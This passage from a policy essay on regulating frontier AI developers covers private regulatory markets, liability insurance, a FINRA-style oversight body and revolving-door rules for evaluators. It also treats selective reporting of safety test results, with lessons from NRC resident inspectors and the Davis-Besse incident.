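*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) starts from the same shortage of public expertise but proposes a different solution. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. They first published the idea in 2019, and it underlies many current proposals for IVOs.

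Under their plan, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes. Every company covered by the law must buy oversight from one of them. The private regulators compete for customers. The government audits them and can set rules to make sure they compete honestly.

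Hadfield and Clark think this would solve two problems. Legislators cannot easily translate their aims into technical requirements for a fast-changing technology, and industry bodies that write such requirements also end up making political choices about acceptable risk. A regulatory market would leave the political choices to governments and the methods to specialists. Competition would encourage them to invent better tools. A private bank regulator, for example, might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions. Hadfield and Clark do not claim the approach would suit every case.

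Private regulators may compete by being lenient. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the most successful strategies, to study how a government could prevent this. In their model, each private regulator first chooses whether to invest in good tests. Investing costs it one unit of profit and gives it a chance of catching unsafe developers. A regulator that doesn't invest breaks even and catches nobody. Developers see whether their regulator has invested before deciding how safe to be, and some cut corners only if it hasn't.

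If the government pays a regulator only for each unsafe developer it catches, a careful regulator that deters unsafe behavior will catch nobody and lose money. Regulators then stop investing in tests, and developers return to unsafe practices. The paper calls these payments "bounty incentives" and warns that governments could easily adopt them by mistake.

The alternative is a "vigilant incentive", which pays the regulator an amount *g* by default and withholds it if the regulator missed unsafe conduct that it should have caught. When developers behave well only under a careful regulator, that regulator earns *g* − 1. A careless one earns nothing, because its developers behave unsafely and it fails to notice. A regulator therefore earns more by being careful whenever *g* is greater than 1. A very large *g* can lead to overregulation where the risks are low.

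Bova and colleagues' result is a useful warning about bounties, but it is less reassuring about regulatory markets than it first appears. It depends on the government discovering what the careless regulator missed, and they accept that governments would need a strong capacity of their own to monitor AI. In their model, the government also pays the incentive. Developers are matched with regulators, so the model does not capture a developer that shops around for the most lenient one.

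### Would developers hire their own referees?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks that letting AI developers shop around for an IVO would ruin the scheme. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies that approved risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The companies that issued the securities chose and paid the agencies, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous.

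Some statistical evidence supports the comparison. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Supporters of IVOs answer that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier that is too lenient. Weil replies that this requires officials who can question technical judgements and resist pressure from powerful firms. If the government had such officials, it would have much less need for private verifiers. The requirements of Bova's model and the experience in Gujarat both support Weil's argument.

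His alternative is compulsory liability insurance. The government would set a minimum amount of cover, and the developer would have to find an insurer to provide it. The insurer would assess the developer's models and safety practices, or hire specialists to do so, and then set a premium. It could make cover conditional on safety improvements and reassess the risk after a major change, such as a new frontier training run. An insurer that was too lenient would eventually lose money on claims.

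Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on electrical goods. Fire insurers backed it from 1894 because they lost money when faulty wiring burned buildings down. American car insurers likewise fund an institute that rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. A post from the Institute for Law & AI explains why an insurer may care more about safety than its customer does. Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours, so the homeowner gets only part of the benefit, while an insurer that covers the whole street gets all of it.

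The argument is good for ordinary losses but much weaker for catastrophes, as Weil acknowledges. An insurer cannot pay out more than it has, so it has no more reason than a paid auditor to worry about damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of extreme risks. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators must after a reactor accident. He argues that tighter security and containment reduce both ordinary and extreme risks. This is probably true of theft and escapes, but it is less clear that it is true of every danger.

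Trout (2025) also sees potential in insurance for frontier AI, but only if the government designs it carefully. He suggests a mandate that focuses on catastrophic rather than routine risks and encourages a specialised insurer or a mutual, which its policyholders own. He would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. This ban seems essential, because a developer that owned its insurer would again be hiring its own assessor.

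Insurers may not want the job. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the retreat chiefly to a lack of information, since insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed good ways to verify their customers' security. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any history of losses, and that they can charge more when a developer is hard to assess.

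This lack of information also gives supporters of IVOs a reply, since an insurer needs somebody to tell it which developers are safe. A Fortune (2026) article in favour of independent verification says that outsiders cannot independently distinguish a frontier company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, makes a further concession to the critics. It says that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and that a competitive market fits voluntary verification more naturally. Fathom accepts that people can reasonably disagree about whether to have one IVO or a competitive market, but it wants a growing number of IVOs for both kinds of verification.

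A licensing agency could stop developers from choosing their verifiers without waiting for an insurance market. It could assign IVOs to developers and pay the IVOs from a levy, much as in Gujarat, and insurers could use the results. The main drawback would be weaker competition, because verifiers could no longer win customers with better methods. The agency could partly make up for this by giving more work to verifiers whose findings held up in repeat checks. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill have their own pay rules.

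### An industry-funded regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of private oversight, a single standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Industry would pay for the body, independent technical experts would sit on its board, and the federal government would supervise it.

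Three days later Bloomberg's Eastland and Cook reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing. The new regulator would report to the SEC and give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. The plan was partly a response to complaints from developers. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed one of its own before release at the government's request. Bloomberg's sources could not say how the regulator would be funded or what tests it would run. By September, Gadinis was describing a regulator that would report to a Treasury official, so the choice of supervisor may have changed.

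Thomas (2026), who had proposed such a body in April, gives the fullest design in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and Thomas would likewise give independent governors a majority of two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors jointly, so no company would have a guaranteed seat. Terms would last more than four years, and only the board could remove its members. Thomas hopes this would prevent the President from dismissing them, although private regulators face their own constitutional limits.

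A new independent governor would need majority support from both the sitting independent governors and the industry governors. Thomas intends this to produce governors whom the industry respects. It would also let developers veto anyone they expected to be difficult, which seems a serious drawback.

Thomas's funding plan is better. It would place the levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. A statute would set the levy's upper and lower limits as percentages of spending on computing. No developer could then threaten to withhold its contribution, and the regulator could pay engineers around $1 million a year, a salary Congress does not pay civil servants. But the regulator's funding would not be fully separate from developers, because some companies, such as Google, both sell computing power and train frontier models.

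An agency built around the Commerce Department's testing centre would supervise the regulator. It would approve the regulator's rules and budget, hear appeals and punish the regulator for neglecting its duties. If the regulator failed to respond adequately to a request for a rule, the agency could write one itself. Thomas relies on this threat to stop the industry from writing one weak set of rules and leaving it unchanged. The threat depends on the agency knowing enough to write better rules and on the President allowing it to do so.

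The Council on Foreign Relations article says that a body based on FINRA could be reasonable, but it compares company-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies. It also warns that public members of the board may acquire conflicts of interest over time, even if they keep their majority. It proposes using only funds from outside the industry to pay for deciding what counts as "safe" and "tested", while AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment. It also calls for guaranteed access to models, because even a well-funded evaluator can examine only what a developer lets it see.

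Others would keep private bodies in a supporting role. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory organizations can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to examine each major developer from the start. Under its framework (ARI, 2026), accredited private verifiers might later add to this work, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

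Thomas concedes that Congress could, in theory, give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including a levy, high salaries and faster procedures. He answers that Congress has never done so for a direct regulator but has repeatedly done it for self-regulatory organizations. This point concerns what Congress will pass and gives no reason to think an industry body would be harder to capture.

The plan's prospects had become uncertain by early October. President Trump preferred a voluntary framework of outside audits and internal controls, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a task force on AI. It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on the risks and on what the federal government should be responsible for, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. Clayton used to chair the SEC, so he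 knows the FINRA model well. But he has said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports. Bessent said in October that people at the laboratories must accept responsibility and called on the industry to police itself. That could mean either a supervised body with a compulsory levy or a voluntary one that developers pay for only as long as they like its findings.

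## Staff who come from the firms or hope to join them

A regulator with a secure budget still has to hire people who can evaluate frontier models. Most of them work for a developer, used to work for one, or could get a job at one, and some own shares whose value depends on the next release. A developer may not need to offer them anything improper, because they can work out which findings a future employer would welcome.

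Universities are a limited alternative source of staff. Most new AI PhDs join companies, and private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, according to Hatheway. Academics therefore often depend on partnerships with companies to run their experiments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, also receives computing credits from laboratories it works with. Pay also makes recruitment harder, as the salaries of around $1 million in Thomas's plan suggest.

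### Rules for people arriving from a developer

A divestment rule makes new officials sell their shares in the firms they will oversee. Publicly traded shares are easy to sell, but shares in a private developer may not be, and an employee who leaves before her shares vest usually loses them. Divestment could therefore cost an engineer more than several years of a government salary. The rule should also cover indirect stakes, such as shares in a cloud company that has invested in a developer.

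Recusal means an official stays out of decisions in which she has an interest. It is less of a burden on her than divestment, but it suits an industry with many firms better than one with five. A former employee of one developer could avoid all work on its models and still benefit it through a harsh finding against a rival.

A secondment is a temporary loan of staff. If a developer lends an engineer to the regulator and keeps paying her, she is in much the same position as Boeing's inspectors, who work for the FAA on a Boeing salary. The regulator can reduce the conflict by paying her itself and keeping her away from her employer's models. It also has to keep her away from rivals' secrets, because she will return to her employer. Together, these restrictions may leave her little useful work.

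A cap on the share of staff with industry experience addresses the shared outlook that can develop without any money changing hands. But it doesn't limit how much influence those staff have. If a fifth of the staff come from developers and only they can interpret the test results, the regulator may still share the developers' outlook. Nuclear regulators rotate their inspectors to address a related problem, overfamiliarity with a site.

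### Gifts and later jobs: American bank examiners

American law on bank examiners has separate rules for gifts and later jobs. *18 USC 212* makes it a crime for a bank's officers, directors or employees to give a loan or gratuity to anyone who examines the bank or has authority to do so. Section 213 makes it a crime for an examiner to accept one. Either offense can bring a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and a further fine equal to the value of the loan or gift. The examiner also becomes ineligible to hold that office.

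Neither section mentions a corrupt purpose, so prosecutors should find them easier to use than the offence of obstructing a bank examination. Congress made an exception that lets an examiner have a credit card, or a mortgage on her main home, on the same terms as other customers. A similar law for AI could let evaluators buy a chatbot subscription at the public price but prohibit gifts of computing credits.

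The rule on later jobs took effect on 17 December 2005, according to the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005). The statute, 12 U.S.C. § 1820(k), is available from GovInfo, the government's publishing service. Its main elements are:

- Coverage. The ban applies to anyone who spent at least two of their last 12 months at a federal banking agency or Federal Reserve bank as the senior examiner of a particular bank or its holding company, or in an equivalent role.
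- Duration and conduct. For one year after leaving, that person may not knowingly accept pay from the bank, or from a company that controls it, as an employee, officer, director or consultant.
- Waiver. The head of the agency may lift the ban in an individual case by certifying in writing that this would not affect the integrity of supervision.
- Penalty. The agency must impose a civil penalty of up to $250,000, an order that removes the person from the job and bars them from the banking industry for up to five years, or both.

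The ban is narrow and applies only to senior examiners. A 2008 edition of the OCC's rules for national banks defines a senior examiner as someone with continuing, broad and lead responsibility for examining a bank, who deals routinely with its staff and spends a substantial part of their time on it. A junior examiner on the same team can join the bank the day after resigning, and the senior examiner can go straight to a competitor. The penalties fall only on the examiner, so the bank risks little by offering a job.

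This narrow scope makes sense in banking, where an examiner barred from one of thousands of banks can find work at many others. It would work less well for frontier AI. A lead evaluator barred only from the developer she had tested could immediately join its closest rival, and the hope of doing so might influence how she treated both. A ban covering every frontier developer would prevent this, but it would also exclude her from most of her profession for a year.

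### Do later jobs affect decisions?

The best evidence that they do comes from the US patent office. Law firms usually file patent applications on inventors' behalf, patent examiners decide whether to grant them, and many examiners later join those firms. After two years, an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners.

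They found that examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. The difference was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points, in a sample where 63% of applications succeeded. The lower figures come from comparisons that allow for how lenient each examiner generally was and how often each firm generally succeeded. The office assigns applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners could not pick easy cases from a firm they liked.

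It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for the favouritism, such as respect for a firm's work, that also fits three other findings. Examiners were more generous to other firms in their future employer's postal district, which they might also have hoped to join. The favouritism was weaker in years when firms were hiring few examiners. Other inventors cited the patents that examiners granted to their future employers 21% to 27% less often than comparable patents, which suggests that the inventions were less important. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that the pattern doesn't require an explicit deal, since a tacit understanding would also produce it.

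Evidence from the SEC's trial lawyers suggests the opposite. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Lawyers trying to please future employers should have been softer on the companies they sued, though they might instead have been tougher to show off their skill.

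On average, the second explanation fitted better. The more a lawyer's next firm specialised in defending clients against the SEC, the tougher that lawyer's cases had tended to be. When the next firm was at the 75th percentile of specialisation rather than a middling level, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and the SEC was 7.4% more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant.

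But some outcomes were weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when their new firm already employed many former SEC lawyers. The study covers only cases the SEC filed, so it would miss a lawyer who did a company a favour by persuading colleagues not to sue. The SEC does not publish data on people it investigated but never charged. In a broader review, *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) called the research on the SEC's revolving door inconclusive.

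The two studies are compatible because the employers wanted different things. A law firm that files patent applications benefits directly when an examiner grants them. A firm that defends companies against the SEC loses nothing when an SEC lawyer beats another firm's client, and it may want to hire that lawyer.

An AI evaluator's position looks closer to the patent examiner's, because the company she tests might also hire her. However, developers employ people to find flaws in their own models, so an evaluator who discovers a dangerous capability also demonstrates a skill they hire for. I expect the wish to impress a future employer to outweigh favouritism when she is looking for flaws. Favouritism is probably a bigger danger when she has to decide whether a flaw should delay a release.

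Private assessors can also favor future employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research showing that credit-rating analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later joined, although the effect was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation.

There is less evidence about people moving in the other direction. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between the cases of SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those of their colleagues. This is a reason to be cautious about strict caps on staff with industry experience. But a lawyer who leaves a firm does not usually keep shares in it, so the finding is weak evidence on whether an engineer should be allowed to keep shares in her former firm.

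### What strict rules cost in recruitment

The usual objection to cooling-off periods is that good people will refuse the job. Tabakovic and Wollmann also make this point and warn that their results alone do not justify restricting where officials may work afterwards. The prospect of a better job may also make officials work harder while in government.

Restrictions on later work may deter fewer recruits than the objection implies. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses payroll data on 22 million federal employees, for whom some of these restrictions begin once their basic salary passes a threshold. It finds a suspicious number of salaries just below the threshold, especially at agencies with broad regulatory powers, so staff evidently value their freedom to leave. Yet in a summary of the study, also titled *Closing the Revolving Door*, Drexel LeBow estimates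 that tighter restrictions would reduce the supply of labour to the public sector by only 0.14%, and that removing all restrictions would make regulators almost 3% more lenient.

These estimates cover the whole public sector. AI specialists are more likely than most civil servants to have an offer from a frontier developer, so the loss among them could be much larger. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that restrictions should vary with the agency an official leaves and the job she takes, which seems right for AI regulators.

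The salary findings are also a reason not to base post-employment restrictions on pay. Congressional staff who earn at least 75% of a member's salary may not lobby their former employers for a year, and Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that staff salaries there also cluster below the threshold. A pay threshold would be a particularly bad choice for an AI regulator, which needs to raise salaries. The bank examiners' rule avoids the problem by covering people according to their duties.

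A milder rule would let former officials work for a developer but ban them from contacting the regulator on its behalf. This would make it easier for the regulator to recruit, but it leaves a large gap. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC for its clients for a year, but as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* observed, he could still advise them behind the scenes. A former evaluator's private knowledge of how the regulator tests models might be worth more to an AI developer than her contacts.

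A reasonable compromise would be to ban lead evaluators from working for any developer they had recently tested and to pay them during the ban. The regulator would have to budget for former evaluators, but that is probably better than failing to hire them. Other staff could face a shorter ban on contact and be required to stop working on a developer's models as soon as they begin discussing a job with it.

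### Protection from personal lawsuits

Officials also need protection from lawsuits against them personally. Fannie Mae alleged that employees of its regulator might have acted criminally, and a developer could accuse an evaluator of leaking a trade secret or damaging its business with a false finding. Even a hopeless lawsuit can frighten someone who might have to pay a lawyer for years, especially if the company can afford to lose.

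The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and banking supervisors, has core principles for banking supervision that call for laws to protect supervisors and their staff from lawsuits over what they do, or fail to do, in good faith while carrying out their duties. The principles also call for adequate protection against the cost of defending those lawsuits.

Immunity means that an official should win if she is sued over her work, but she may need a lawyer to establish that it applies. The agency should pay her legal costs as the case proceeds, because if it pays only after she wins, she has to find the money in the meantime. It should also pay if she has left the agency, since a company can wait until then to sue. Both protections should cover failures to act, because people harmed by a model might sue the evaluator who did not stop it.

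The protection applies only to officials who act in good faith, so it does not cover one who took a bribe or invented a test result. Personal immunity need not prevent a developer from challenging the regulator's decision, because a court can overturn a mistaken order without holding the evaluator personally liable. Private assessors face similar threats, and some AI proposals would give immunity to licensed assessors too.

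### Ball's private overseers and the EU's scientific panel

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, applies several of these staffing rules to private bodies. He proposes that a government commission should license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that choose to join. Certified developers would gain protection from some lawsuits over their users' misuse of models. The licensed bodies would have to show that they were independent of industry, but Ball expects that some of their experts would come from frontier developers and might still have a financial stake in those companies.

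Ball suggests requiring divestment, keeping people with recent experience in the frontier industry off the bodies' boards, and setting a legal cap on the share of staff with industry experience. The government's regular audits of each body could check for conflicts of interest. The board rule divides the work sensibly, because it lets former company engineers run the tests while others set the policy. But Ball does not specify what counts as recent or what the cap should be. He also omits a cooling-off period, so his proposals do little about an assessor who hopes to work for the developer she is certifying.

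The EU has already put its rules for outside experts into practice. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel that advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks from general-purpose models. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, and it can have up to 60 members, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Members serve renewable two-year terms, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

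Article 68 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bars members of the scientific panel from seeking or taking instructions from anyone and requires them to publish a declaration of their interests. It also requires the AI Office to manage potential conflicts of interest. Article 10 of the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the regulation that sets out the details, also bars members from being employees of an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence.

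The Commission relaxed these rules before adopting them. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the October 2024 draft required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, while the final version focuses on independence from providers. The original requirement might have excluded a large share of the people worth appointing.

The ban on employment and contracts applies only during a member's term, so on its own it would let someone leave a developer shortly before joining the panel and return soon afterwards. The ban also does not cover shareholdings. The main safeguard against those is the public declaration, backed by the AI Office's duty to manage conflicts. This arrangement is less strict than the rule for senior bank examiners. That is defensible for part-time advisers who cannot block a release themselves, but it would be too lenient for an official with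 that power.

The harder cases will probably involve university researchers. An academic whose laboratory relies on a developer's computing credits may well have a contract with that developer, and the Commission must then decide whether the contract could affect her independence. If the Commission always decides that such contracts could, it will lose many of the experts who do not already work for a developer.

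## Getting information when the firm holds the technical knowledge

An evaluator who owns no shares in a developer and does not want to work for one can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer chooses which results she sees, even if everything it tells her is true.

Suppose a regulator allows the release of any model that passes a safety test. One model behaves differently from run to run and has a 50% chance of passing each independent run. The company runs the test five times and reports the best result. The chance of five failures in a row is 1 in 32, so the company will have a genuine pass to report about 97% of the time. If it had to report all five runs, the regulator would see at least one failure about 97% of the time.

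A model that passes a single run with probability *p* will pass at least once in *n* independent runs with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, a model that passes one run in five will pass at least once in ten runs about 89% of the time. The probability is lower if the runs tend to succeed or fail together, for example because they all use the same few prompts.

A company can also try several tests and submit the most flattering result, or test one version of a model and release another. If the test is meant to reveal a dangerous ability, the company can get a reassuring result by not trying very hard. A model that fails to plan a cyberattack after an hour of prompting might succeed with better tools and a week's work. All of this can happen without bad intent, because engineers who believe their model is safe will look for a bug when it fails a test and are less likely to look for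 one when it passes.

A ban on false statements does not cover a report that gives only the best of five results, so the law also has to require completeness. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, requires information from its licensees to be "complete and accurate in all material respects".

### Powers to check the firm's account

The power to demand documents takes the fewest resources to use. In the best-of-five case, the regulator should ask for the original test logs, because a summary would contain only the pass. But this doesn't work if officials don't know a log exists or the company didn't keep it. The law would have to make developers record their tests automatically, before anyone knows the results.

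A duty to disclose failed tests goes further, because the company has to report them without being asked. The company could register the model version, the number of runs and the pass mark before testing, then report every run. The main objection is that AI engineers run informal tests all day, so a duty to report them all would give the regulator too much data to review and might lead companies to test less. A narrower duty could cover the tests a company relies on when it claims a model is safe, plus any result that suggests a serious danger, whatever the test was for.

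Regulators can also run the tests themselves. If a regulator ran a test ten times independently, a model that passes half the time would pass all ten runs only about once in a thousand attempts. Engineers in Gujarat provided the same kind of check by repeating a sample of pollution readings. To test an AI model, the regulator would need the version the company intends to release, sometimes with its safeguards switched off, and enough time and computing power to look for abilities the company missed.

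Unannounced inspections could be useful for software, though less obviously than for a factory. Inspectors could find out which unreleased models employees already use, who can copy a model's weights, and whether the stored logs match the ones the company sent. With a week's notice, a company could change the first two.

Inspectors may learn more from employees if no manager is listening. Section 20 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act lets an inspector question anyone likely to have relevant information, and exclude everyone else except a companion of that person's choice. Prosecutors cannot use the answers against the person who gave them, which should make an engineer more willing to admit that she left out a failed test run. Letting employees choose a companion is a weakness, because a company may urge them to choose its lawyer.

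Employees know which results were left out of the report, so they also need a safe way to approach the regulator first. The EU's AI Act extends the general EU law on whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the Act. They may go directly to the authorities without telling their employer, and an employer that punishes them has to prove it had another reason. California's frontier AI law gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer on another team who notices a missing result may have to rely on general employment law.

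A law that protected employees only when they reported illegal conduct would leave a gap. Reporting only the best of five runs may be legal, so an employee who revealed it would be unprotected unless the law also covered reports of danger. Confidentiality agreements can also silence people. The NRC's rules forbid its licensees from punishing employees who give it safety information, and from making agreements that discourage them from doing so. After the 737 MAX crashes, inspectors at American aircraft manufacturers gained a similar right to speak directly to their regulator.

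### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives several of these powers to its resident inspectors, employees who each work full time at a particular nuclear plant. The NRC's predecessor first tried resident inspection in 1974, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The NRC adopted it in 1977 but had placed only 20 inspectors by 1978. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, it hurried to expand the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors.

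Their rights come from section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations, in the version that FindLaw reproduces. The plant's owner must:

- let NRC inspectors examine its records, premises and activities
- provide a rent-free office on site, for the inspectors' exclusive use, where nobody can see or overhear them
- give inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and met the security and safety rules
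- at power reactors, make sure that employees and contractors do not warn anyone that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to

The last duty is unusual because it covers a helpful telephone call from the front gate, which few people would consider obstruction. The private office also matters because a worker can talk there without a supervisor hearing.

The meaning of "unfettered" was open to dispute. One plant operator, quoted in an NRC document, said that an inspector who arrived outside working hours might have to wait for an escort before entering some areas. The operator argued that, given the need for safety and security, such a minor delay did not conflict with the rule. Concern in the NRC's regional offices led the agency's lawyers to issue guidance on the wording.

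An inspector who spends years at one plant may start to see it as its managers do. The NRC (2013) therefore limited each resident inspector's tour to seven years. The March 2025 edition of the same chapter, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, omits the limit, which may still appear in another document. The 2025 edition, which the NRC (2026) still listed as current in July, requires inspectors to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site and their own managers to assess their objectivity every year. It defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism", so an inspector who becomes hostile also fails to meet the standard.

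Sending an inspector elsewhere for a week is a weak substitute for reassigning them. But a regulator loses expertise when it rotates inspectors, as the NRC (1997) recognised when its commissioners asked staff how to balance objectivity against continuity. At the time, the average experience of resident inspectors was falling, and the number leaving had risen in each of the previous four years. The choice would be harder for an AI regulator because it would have few developers to rotate inspectors among, and each inspector who moved would take knowledge of one company's secrets into a rival's office.

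### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio owned by FirstEnergy, came close to a serious accident in 2002 even though it had two resident inspectors with all these rights.

In the spring of 2001, inspections at a plant in South Carolina found large cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut down its reactor for refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order that would have shut down the plant, then compromised on a mid-February shutdown.

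The inspection found cracked tubes, as the NRC had expected. It also led to the unexpected discovery that acid from the leaking tubes had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the lid's six inches of steel, leaving only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, describes the damage in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). If the lining had burst and the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

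The NRC's inspector general examined the decision to allow the delay. His report of December 2002 made five findings, which the commissioners reproduced with their rebuttals in the NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003):

- The wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had driven the delay "in large part".
- The December deadline was a practical choice with no scientific basis, so staff struggled to defend it when people asked why that date mattered.
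- The NRC seemed to have slipped into demanding absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, when it should have asked whether there was reasonable assurance of safety.
- The official responsible had sent the commissioners a draft shutdown order but told the inspector general that he never intended to issue it, because he thought he lacked a legal basis. None of his colleagues had raised that concern.
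- Staff accepted FirstEnergy's extra precautions without fully understanding them, and did not record the analysis behind their decision.

The commissioners accepted part of the last finding and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". They pointed out that the NRC had always allowed operators to justify a later date. The expert staff had agreed unanimously that running until 16 February raised no significant safety concern. The cracks were within the range the staff had predicted, but nobody deciding on the delay knew about the hole.

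This defence has since become much weaker. GAO's consultants concluded that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepts. The NRC also had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, and took more than a year to explain its decision. GAO said the process lacked credibility, but the records were too sparse for it to judge whether the decision itself was reasonable.

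FirstEnergy's justification, on which the commissioners relied, was also partly false. In 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC. The Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) describes the agreement, which deferred prosecution. Prosecutors alleged that two employees and a contractor had claimed to inspect parts of the lid that nobody could have inspected, and that the two employees had supplied photographs with misleading captions. The indictment also accused them of cutting shots of "substantial deposits of boric acid" from an inspection video, according to The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine*. Such cuts would mislead in much the same way as reporting only the best of five runs, since everything left in the video is real.

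The $28 million was about 3% of FirstEnergy's annual income. The NRC (2006) had separately fined the company $5.45 million, the agency's largest fine ever. The two-year shutdown cost FirstEnergy far more, roughly $640 million.

Deception explains only part of the failure, because the NRC already had plenty of evidence. The air coolers had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but they kept filling with boric acid and needed cleaning 28 times by May 2001. Radiation monitor filters, which normally lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown one of the resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector told GAO that he didn't remember them and wouldn't have thought them important at the time.

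The inspectors could go anywhere in the plant, but they did not know what rust and acid together might mean, so they did not fully pass on what they saw to colleagues who might have understood it. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected less and asked fewer questions. From 2000, new rules kept minor issues out of inspection reports, which could exclude each clogged filter even though hundreds of them together were a warning.

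The NRC gave its inspectors more training after the accident, but in 2005 it also revised its manual to emphasise that they should not track minor findings over time. The 2025 edition still tells managers to prevent this. The instruction presumably keeps inspectors focused on serious problems, but it would also discourage them from drawing the chart that could have exposed the leak at Davis-Besse. An AI regulator should probably track minor findings over time, since small oddities in a model's behaviour may be the only early sign of a problem nobody has identified yet.

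### What the EU can demand from AI developers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over companies that provide general-purpose models, which the Commission's AI Office exercises. An investigation can go through four stages:

1. The AI Office may start with a "structured dialogue", an organised discussion with the company about matters such as its internal tests and safeguards. This step is optional.
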